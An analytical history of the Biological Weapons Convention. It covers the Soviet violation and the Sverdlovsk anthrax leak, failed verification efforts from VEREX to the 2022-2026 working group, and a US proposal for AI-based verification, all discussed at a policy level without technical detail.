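Many of the scientists may not have known that the work was illegal. The newspaper *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had taken effect, but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Former Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes knew of it, but their superiors told them the Americans were breaking it too.

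The convention gave foreign governments no right to inspect, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. When the parties began exchanging voluntary declarations in the late 1980s, the Soviet ones described only defensive work.

Western governments also had poor intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call American information from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and find it only somewhat better in the 1980s. The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the earlier American programme from published reports. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in American work before 1969. This supports Matthew Meselson's old warning that American scientists were doing the hard early work for other countries.

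Despite some Western reluctance to accuse Moscow, Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan sent six or seven formal protests about a suspicious anthrax outbreak. Soviet diplomats answered that Washington was harming the convention and destroying détente. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet, stated outright that the Soviet programme violated the convention.

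The same booklet accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Refugees there had described a poisonous "yellow rain", but Meselson and other investigators found that the evidence did not support the charge. The booklet therefore presented a correct accusation alongside a discredited one. In May 1989 American officials were still exchanging questions about biological facilities with the Soviet embassy, according to the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989). The United States had made loud public accusations when its evidence was weak, but it chose to handle the matter quietly once it had a good witness.

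### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military institute in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk, which had 1.2 million people and lay east of the Urals. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machinery then ran for several hours, according to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

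People began to fall ill two days later. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. The authorities gathered patients in one hospital, gave antibiotics to their households, had buildings washed and stray dogs shot, and vaccinated about 47,000 people. Posters warned against uninspected meat. The official story was that people had caught anthrax by eating or handling infected farm animals from south of the city. This was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution.

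That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany printed the first reports and put the dead in the thousands. According to the National Security Archive's collection on the outbreak, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. They concluded that the institute had released anthrax into the air. The accusation became public in March 1980, less than three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet news agency answered with an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

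The analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed within days, but the deaths had gone on for weeks. So they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud.

The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he was not convinced. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and he saw no good evidence of the intestinal anthrax that the analysts' theory required. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians to present their case in the United States. They reported 96 patients, 79 infected through food and 17 through the skin, and 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

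He was wrong, and he had relied heavily on data from a government that would not let outsiders check it. He had some excuse for doubting the intelligence agencies, which had been wrong about yellow rain. He also kept asking to investigate in the city, and when Russia finally let him in, he reversed his conclusion.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they had to work out who had died. They compared a list of 68 names, which the Russian government used to compensate families, with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994)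 reports that the team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

The team held the interviews to find out where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. It knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, a different group from the 66 who died. When the team mapped these patients, 60 were within a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

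Nine patients lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. This helped to fix the date, because the classes began on the morning of 2 April and the men could not have breathed in the spores there any earlier. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April, and weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip between those dates only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings.

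Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages to the south, which lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the compound.

| | Expected if meat was the cause | Expected if the wind carried spores | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of patients | Wherever people bought the meat | A narrow strip downwind | 60 of 66 in one strip |
| Autopsies | Damage mainly in the gut | Damage between the lungs | Damage between the lungs |
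| Wind | No connection | Along the strip just before the first cases | Along the strip on 2 April |
| Animals | Ill well before people | Ill at about the same time | First confirmed deaths on 5 April |

The evidence on animals is the least clear. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the team found no record of an anthrax diagnosis before 5 April. The release alone can explain the long series of deaths, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. By the team's dating, the last fatal case began 40 days after the release.

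The count of 66 deaths is well documented but may be slightly low. Witnesses have put the toll at about 105, and press reports at up to 1,000. The team interviewed no one inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived, so it could have missed victims there. A toll of 1,000 is hard to believe, because relatives' accounts and graves in the rest of the affected area closely matched the official list.

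The map showed that the spores came from the institute, but not why the institute had them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, so the institute could have been doing permitted vaccine research. American weapons veterans ridiculed this estimate and thought pounds of spores must have been released. The better evidence of the institute's purpose came from people who had worked in the programme, who said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax for weapons.

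### Defectors and denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme over several months. Western governments had suspected a violation for years, but David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, believed that only a witness as senior as Pasechnik could get heads of government to take up the matter. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), Kelly judged that inspections had confirmed Pasechnik's account of every site the inspectors visited.

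The Politburo had already begun to worry about exposure. From November 1986 it discussed what its papers called "Special Problems", because a planned treaty on chemical weapons was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The leaders decided to destroy the biological stocks but keep the rest of the programme. The prospect of inspections under another treaty thus did more to shrink the Soviet arsenal than the convention had in its first 11 years, although the military and Biopreparat won repeated delays and the destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

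After Pasechnik left, officials quarrelled over what to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and telling it that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Hoffman (2010) published papers on this dispute from a Central Committee official's files in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

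The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg's testimony puts it in mid-March, but May must be right. Hoffman cites a Soviet official's notes of the meeting and a letter about the programme that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for the arms industry, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev on 15 May. Leitenberg's own slides also give May.

Officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners. In his letter, Zaikov told the Soviet president about the programme but left things out and claimed that the Americans had one too. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the protest, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him that "none of what is written here is true".

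Western leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to Leitenberg's slides, Gorbachev first said he would find out, then said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard the Americans did. Shevardnadze's August 1990 talking points for the American secretary of state, translated as *Biological weapons*, included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that "Lying is always unproductive".

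Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the biological weapons program when he denied it existed. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear, but Zaikov's letter leaves little doubt that Gorbachev knew about the program when he made his later denials.

It is harder to explain why Gorbachev did not end the programme, since he gave up tens of thousands of tanks over the objections of the same generals. Leitenberg's best answer is that by 1990 Gorbachev was losing control of the country and relied on the military and the KGB, including for information. The American and British governments did not want to weaken him further, so they kept the dispute private. This was a reasonable choice while German reunification and nuclear cuts were under negotiation, but it spared the Soviet government the public pressure that might have helped those who favoured more openness.

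Shevardnadze's offer led to the first visits in January 1991, when American and British experts saw four Biopreparat institutes. Long negotiations beforehand had given the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, the hosts closed some laboratories to the visitors, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo, the site of Vector, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said a milling machine was for grinding salt.

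Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, he told President George Bush that the American accusations were right. He banned the programme by decree in April and in May publicly blamed the military for the outbreak. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but left them in their posts. That autumn Alibekov defected to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed how large the programme had been.

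### Why the joint inspections failed

Another defector reported in 1992 that the work was continuing. The United States and Britain protested again, and on 14 September the three governments issued a joint statement in which Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. According to Leitenberg, Russia also committed to opening its military institutes. People usually call this arrangement the trilateral process.

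It began with a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute that November. Kelly writes that the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

A British minister told Parliament that American and British officials had visited four Russian facilities, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). They found evidence of past weapons work at three of them, including large production lines in buildings reinforced against attack and rooms designed for filling weapons. Some of the facilities shared their sites with other organisations, but the Russian hosts counted each legal entity as a separate site, so inspecting a neighbouring organisation would have used up one of the four visits.

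Russia insisted on visits in return. In early 1994 its officials toured an animal disease laboratory in New York State, a vaccine company in Liverpool and two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The United States and Britain were trying to resolve a specific suspicion about Russia, but the reciprocal visits made the process look like a dispute among three equally suspect countries.

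The talks then turned to rules for further visits. Russian negotiators wanted a two-day limit, agreed definitions and access to American military medical laboratories abroad before they would open their own military sites. They said the earlier visits had produced false accusations because there had been no proper rules. The process ended in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent a letter that the American secretary of state never answered.

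Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for wrecking the talks, while Kelly sees a shared lack of will. The order of events supports Leitenberg on the cause, because Russian demands had blocked the military visits long before 1996. But the unanswered letter suggests that Washington had lost interest by the end. It had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. Secrecy may also have made the process easier to abandon. The British government had refused to publish its exchanges with Moscow (Hansard 1993), so legislators and newspapers had little information with which to press it.

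The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, and the Russians dismantled some equipment. No foreign inspector reached the three main military institutes, which are still the main focus of suspicion.

### Why the Soviet leaders did it

One common explanation for the Soviet violation is that Soviet leaders did not believe President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that it continued, but never showed them any evidence. When the United States invited Soviet officials to see its converted facilities, they responded with disdain. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons programme after 1971. By the 1980s, at least, the claim that the American programme continued looks more like a justification for the Soviet programme than the reason for it.

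The United States had encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. They did not tell the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the operation had ended by the middle of that year.

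Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the disinformation "a horrendous mistake" in their book and thought it might have reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that it did not affect the decision to expand the programme. He had found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen or in any account of the scientists' proposal that led to the decision, and none of his informants had heard of it. This evidence is good for the programme's later years but weaker for 1971, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and spies' reports would have reached very few people. The disinformation probably did not cause the expansion, but nobody can rule out that it made the decision easier.

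As in the earlier model of two rivals, breaking the ban looked better whether or not Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating, provided that nobody found out. If the Americans had kept their weapons, the Soviet Union would want its own, and if they had given them up, it could gain an advantage over them. Leitenberg's slides list the opportunity to gain this advantage among the possible motives.

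The initiative seems to have come from scientists. In 1971 a group of leading biologists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, wrote to the Central Committee that the new molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas describes the scientists as playing "the military card" to bring genetic engineering to their country. Leitenberg calls their motive parochial, since they were competing for money and laboratories. The Ministry of Defence was unenthusiastic, and its institutes continued to rely partly on the old methods.

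This explanation fits the results best. The programme built up enormous research and production capacity but weak means of delivery, and Leitenberg has found no plan for using the weapons. Its stockpile held only older, unmodified agents. A general staff with a clear use in mind would probably have started with the delivery systems, whereas an alliance of scientists and arms officials would have wanted institutes and budgets, which is mostly what the Soviet Union got. Hope in genetic engineering still mattered, because party leaders are unlikely to have paid for a biology programme from which they expected no benefit.

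People in the Soviet system could benefit from the programme even if American officials were right that germ weapons had little military value.

### Did they consider the danger to their own people?

Soviet officials knew from experience that germs could escape. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's biological institute near Moscow, infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms and infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin decided that the institute had endangered the city's population and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

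The response in 1979 was similar. Yeltsin recalled that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had ordered the military to scrap its production facilities in Sverdlovsk, but that the work only moved elsewhere. The Soviet Union built a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan. Both times, the leaders moved the work because of the danger to a large city but did not end it.

Moving the work protects people from anthrax leaking from a vent, but much less from a contagious disease, as Berlin's journey had shown. The American programme had mostly avoided contagious agents, but the Soviet military made weapons from plague and smallpox. By 1980 health workers had eradicated smallpox and many countries were ending vaccination against it, so an escape would have endangered people who had never heard of the programme. If the likely targets were in Europe and China, even a successful attack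 could have started an epidemic that spread back across the Soviet border.

The programme wrote safety rules for its laboratories, so its managers gave some thought to accidents. But they still let thousands of people live inside Compound 19, on the edge of a large city. On 2 April 1979, the wind carried the spores south, away from the city centre.

Secrecy probably added to the deaths. Meselson and colleagues collected dates showing that at least 14 people had died before doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. It isn't clear when the institute's staff realised what had happened. If they knew on the first day, a warning would have given hospitals more than a week to treat patients for anthrax. The military took little part in the medical response, and health workers were looking for bad meat because of the official story.

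The Central Committee papers that have become public date from the programme's last years and contain a good deal about how to answer foreign accusations. Only the closed archives could show whether anyone in 1971 asked what would happen if a contagious weapon got out.

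## Attempts since 1991 to check the biological weapons ban

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. When they met in September 1991, American and British officials had been privately questioning the Soviet government for more than a year, and UN inspectors had just started work in Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War that February. The conference set up a group of government experts to study how the parties might check on one another.

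### Why the ban is hard to check

The main difficulty in checking the ban is dual use, since vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same tanks. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think dual use may make true verification impossible.

A violator also does not need to keep a stockpile for inspectors to find. A government can store a few frozen vials of bacteria and grow the rest when it wants a weapon, which is why the Soviet Union kept its spare factories. Bacteria that divide every half-hour would multiply about 280 trillion-fold in a day if they did not run out of food or room first.

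Companies fear for their trade secrets. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator in the later talks, explained in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that a plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market and even the layout of its equipment can show how it produces more cheaply than its rivals.

Governments are just as protective of their defensive research, which can look like weapons work. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that a Pentagon team had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The team grew harmless bacteria to learn what a terrorist or a hostile state could do. A foreign inspector who found the factory would have had to rely on the Americans' word about its purpose.

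### What the VEREX experts concluded

The group, which became known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. It examined 21 possible measures, according to its *Report* (1993). Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking equipment sales, photographing sites from satellites and requiring governments to declare what they had. Others required inspectors to visit a site, where they might interview staff, audit records, take samples or examine workers medically. The experts asked how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, how much money it would require, and how much it would harm research or expose commercial secrets.

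The experts found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying. Combining measures might work better. For example, inspectors could visit a building and compare what they found with what the state had declared. But the experts tried out only five combinations, and warned that some weaknesses would remain and that combining measures could add new ones. They agreed that some measures would strengthen the convention, mainly by increasing confidence that states were keeping it, but they did not promise that these measures would catch violators.

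The Netherlands and Canada had meanwhile held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. However, the trials could not show whether inspectors would catch a company that was violating the ban.

### Iraq

Iraq was the second country known to have cheated, although its legal position differed from the Soviet Union's. It signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so it was only a signatory when it made its weapons. After ratifying, it broke the convention as a full party by hiding the programme and keeping its main factory.

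The UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq, and gave it powers that no treaty inspector has. Its teams could enter any site without notice, seize documents and take samples. They flew their own helicopters and received photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it had satisfied the inspectors.

In August 1991 Iraq admitted to some military research on germs but denied making weapons. That autumn inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, which its managers said made animal feed. The plant stayed open for more than four years after the visit.

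The inspectors made progress by tracing Iraq's purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, mostly in 1988. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq could not explain this, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and in 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of the Al Hakam plant.

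UNSCOM had exposed the production programme before the defection, but it learned the extent of the weapons only afterwards. It never found an intact arsenal. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, which was probably true, but it had kept too few records to prove it.

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and their successors, who arrived in November 2002, found no active programme. American and British leaders nevertheless took the gaps that missing records had left in Iraq's accounts, along with an informant's false story about mobile germ laboratories, as evidence of hidden weapons, and invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators who then searched the country found no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Inspectors with extraordinary powers had uncovered Iraq's earlier programme but could not convince suspicious governments that it had ended.

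### The draft protocol

After VEREX reported, the parties decided in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding addition to the convention. They gave this task to a new body, the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025) called for reliable measures that covered all relevant facilities but were also cheap and intruded as little as possible. These aims conflicted from the start because so many facilities were relevant.

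Tóth chaired this group too. By 2001 its working text ran to 343 pages, full of brackets around disputed wording, and he replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, governments would have declared certain sites, such as biodefence programmes and laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The decision to investigate would have passed from the Security Council to a council of member states in which no government had a veto.

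| | Who can order an investigation | Access to the site | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | The Security Council, where five states have a veto | Not specified | No set penalty |
| Draft protocol, 2001 | A council of member states | Host may shield sensitive areas | Members could take collective measures or turn to the UN |
| Iraq, 1991 to 1998 | The inspectors themselves | Anywhere, without notice | Oil embargo continues |

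On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the group that the United States would not accept the text, even with changes. His main argument was that there were too many biological sites to inspect them all. Inspectors can regularly visit every plant that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons, because these plants are limited in number and have recognisable equipment. The United States alone had thousands of biological sites that might matter, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he said were the least likely to cheat.

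A simple calculation supports Mahley's view of random visits. If a country has 10,000 capable sites and inspectors choose 100 a year at random, a single weapons laboratory has a 1% chance of a visit in any year and about a 10% chance over a decade. Even a visit might reveal nothing. Mahley said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give complete or accurate information.

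He added that visits would put trade secrets and American biodefence at risk, and that companies might suffer from false accusations. He also objected that some governments wanted to use the protocol to abolish export controls on biological equipment.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The Arms Control Association had warned that rejecting the protocol would be a "stunning mistake". James Leonard, who had negotiated the convention for the United States, testified to Congress alongside Mahley two weeks before the announcement. He thought the protocol was imperfect but would make the country safer, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

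The critics had a good answer on trade secrets, since the trial inspections had gone well and chemical companies were already receiving international inspectors. They could also answer the argument about numbers, because random visits were only one part of the protocol, and investigations would go to particular sites that somebody had reason to suspect. UNSCOM had found its best evidence this way, by asking Iraq to explain an anomaly. But Mahley was probably right that a careful violator could have got through the protocol's routine visits, as Biopreparat's managers had got through the first Western visits by cleaning up beforehand.

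The parties ended up with no protocol. Mahley promised "other ideas and different approaches", but at the review conference that autumn the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. The talks might have failed anyway, because the dispute over export controls was far from settled.

### Russia's complaint and the convention's four staff

For the next two decades the parties held annual meetings at which they could discuss the convention but not negotiate additions to it. The convention's only permanent staff are the four people in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, none of whom are inspectors. Its whole budget, including meetings, has been roughly one to two million dollars a year. The organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year.

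Russia used the convention's existing procedures in 2022. After invading Ukraine, it claimed that the United States was helping to run a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States replied that it was helping Ukraine to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks, and the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme. Russia called a consultative meeting under Article V, which took place in August and September and ended without agreement. In October it became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and asked for a commission of Council members to investigate.

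On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. Fluegel counts the accusations as disinformation, and most governments evidently did not believe them. But the parties had no neutral inspectors to send to settle the matter, and Russia has kept repeating the accusations.

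### The working group of 2022 to 2026

That December the parties agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda again. The group must agree on its report by consensus, so any government can block it. The draft report would create one body to advise on new science and another to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes.

The group had hoped to finish in December 2025, but its session that month ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was due to act on the report. A session in February 2026 made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

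At the start of the August 2026 session, diplomats refused to confirm in the formal meeting wording they had already accepted in private, and on the first day the chairman sent them home early to decide whether they wanted to be serious. By the end they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of how close they were to full agreement, because a government that rejects the last few paragraphs can withdraw its consent to all the others. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in earlier sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification, and exporters and importers of biological equipment still disagreed about trade restrictions.

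Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days left. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the delegates to agree that week.

Even if they do, inspections will not begin, because the draft would only set up another working group to develop measures for checking compliance. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), by Pugwash, an international network of scientists who work on disarmament, argues that the convention needs a verification regime, a proper institution and regular reviews of new science.

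### Trump's proposal to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had opposed a verification protocol since 2001. The United States (2021) said that its officials had re-examined the idea and again found that it would not work.

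The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts that Trump spoke on the subject for less than two minutes and that no plan followed. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, American diplomats invited other countries to join the initiative but submitted no paper on it to the working group that December. They held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who would soon accuse China of a secret nuclear test, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He also said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end.

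Fluegel had argued that the political opening mattered more than the details, since Russia had called the proposal "brilliant". A year later the sceptics look closer to right, because Russia blocked the December agenda despite this praise and American delegates were still resisting binding rules the following August.

AI could search publications, trade records and satellite pictures faster than people can. But VEREX listed all three sources in 1993, and their main limitation has not changed. Secret programmes do not publish their results, and better analysis of a fermenter's sales record does not show what the buyer will grow in it. AI might still have found Iraq's missing growth medium sooner with access to the suppliers' records.

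### Whom the United States accuses now

The US State Department (2025) accuses two parties of running offensive programmes and has doubts about two others.

| | American finding, April 2025 | Yearly declarations to the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Files them, reporting "nothing new to declare" on biodefence |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | One, in 1990, with nothing to report |
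| Iran | Has not given up the intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Toxin research raises concerns; no proof that it eliminated a past programme | Every year since 1989, without mentioning a past programme |

The declarations are not legally required, and more than 110 of the 186 parties that the State Department recognised filed one in 2024. Whether a country files is a poor guide to whether it complies, since Russia and China file regularly and many governments that nobody suspects of violations do not.

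The case against Russia is the strongest. The State Department says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. It is also renovating the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which no foreign inspector reached during the joint visits of the 1990s. None of this proves that scientists there are making weapons, because a defensive laboratory also needs renovating. The evidence that might prove it is secret. In 2021 a Russian spokeswoman dismissed an earlier edition of the department's report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. American intelligence was right about the Soviet Union and badly wrong about Iraq in 2003, so other governments have reason to take the findings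 seriously but also to want to check them.

### What the convention achieves without verification

No government today claims a right to biological weapons. States accused of having them deny it, while nuclear powers generally do not deny having nuclear weapons. CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many people had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit.

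A ban could have this effect without inspectors. A government that must hide a weapon can't use it openly to deter an enemy, so the weapon is worth less to it. The convention also obliges its parties to outlaw biological weapons work in their own countries. When Mahley rejected the protocol, he reminded reporters that all 143 parties were still bound by this duty, according to USINFO (2001). A scientist who joins a secret programme may therefore be committing a crime, and has grounds to refuse or report it.

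Other scholars give more weight to the drawbacks of the weapons themselves. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that making them takes practical skill and good management, which even well-funded programmes often lacked. If so, many governments would have gone without the weapons even if there had been no treaty. American officials had also found, before the convention existed, that the weapons had little military use. The convention did not stop the two known violators, whose governments wanted the weapons. It probably makes the most difference to governments with a mild interest in the weapons and something to lose from a scandal, but this is hard to confirm because a government that considers a programme and drops the idea rarely leaves public evidence of it.

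In June 2001 the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons. The State Department's 2025 report alleges active programmes in two. The lower count does not show that the number of programmes fell, because Rumsfeld counted countries seeking a capability, which is a looser test, and his list probably included Iraq, which by then had no programme.

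## Why these bans could be agreed when others could not

Both treaties were parts of larger proposals. Negotiators dropped underground tests from the Partial Test Ban Treaty and chemical weapons from the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993 or adopt a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

The failed bans make good comparisons with the successful ones because the same governments were discussing both at the same time. A condition that applied equally to two bans cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

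| | Partial test ban, 1963 | Comprehensive test ban, 1963 | Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Chemical weapons ban, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Agreed | Failed | Agreed | Failed |
| Value of what states would give up | Moderate: tests of very large bombs and of weapons' effects | High: most development of new warheads | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | Considerable: a way to answer gas with gas |
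| Substitute | Underground tests | None | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, but only by escalating |
| Visibility of violations | High | Partial: tremors resemble earthquakes | Very low | Low, but factories are easier to recognise |
| Evidence of harm | Fallout in milk and children's teeth | Little from underground tests | Mostly forecasts | Mass casualties in the First World War |
| Public pressure | Strong | Strong | Weak on germs alone | Stronger, after the sheep deaths in Utah and the use of tear gas in Vietnam |
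| States whose consent mattered | Three | Three | Three at first, eventually all | Three at first, eventually all with a chemical industry |

Public pressure and the number of governments do not explain why the 1963 treaty was a partial ban instead of a full one. Many campaigners wanted all tests to stop, and the three governments that signed the partial ban could have signed a full one. The other four conditions all favoured the partial ban, so comparing the two bans doesn't reveal which of those four mattered most.

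In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons but not chemical weapons, even though several conditions favoured a chemical ban. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, the public was angrier about it, and a nerve gas plant is easier to recognise than a germ weapons plant. For biological weapons, there was little evidence of harm, little public pressure and almost no way to catch violators. Governments can evidently agree on a treaty under these conditions, although the Soviet violation suggests that such a treaty may not restrain everyone who signs it.

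Only the value of what states would give up, considered together with the substitutes they had, favours the successful ban in both pairs.

### What four cases cannot settle

Other explanations also fit the four cases. One is that states ban a weapon or test if they think it useless or can easily detect violations. This would explain the bans on tests in the air, which everyone can detect, and on germ weapons, which the American government thought useless. It would also explain why states would not ban underground tests or gas, which they valued and could not easily monitor. A simpler explanation, that states ban only what they value little, fits all four cases too.

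The two explanations lead to different predictions about a weapon that is very valuable and easy to see, such as the battleship. The great powers limited their battleships by treaty in 1922 and again in 1930, when a navy's strength still depended heavily on them. This supports the explanation that includes visibility, although a limit on numbers restricts a navy less than a ban does.

The cases are also not independent. The partial test ban was the fallback when the comprehensive one failed, and Britain separated biological weapons from chemical ones because it expected a ban on the former to be easier. These bans therefore succeeded partly because diplomats had picked out the easy parts. The comparison also leaves out proposals that nobody pursued far enough to fail. It treats a signed treaty as a success, so it includes the Biological Weapons Convention among the successes even though one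 of the convention's main sponsors was breaking it.

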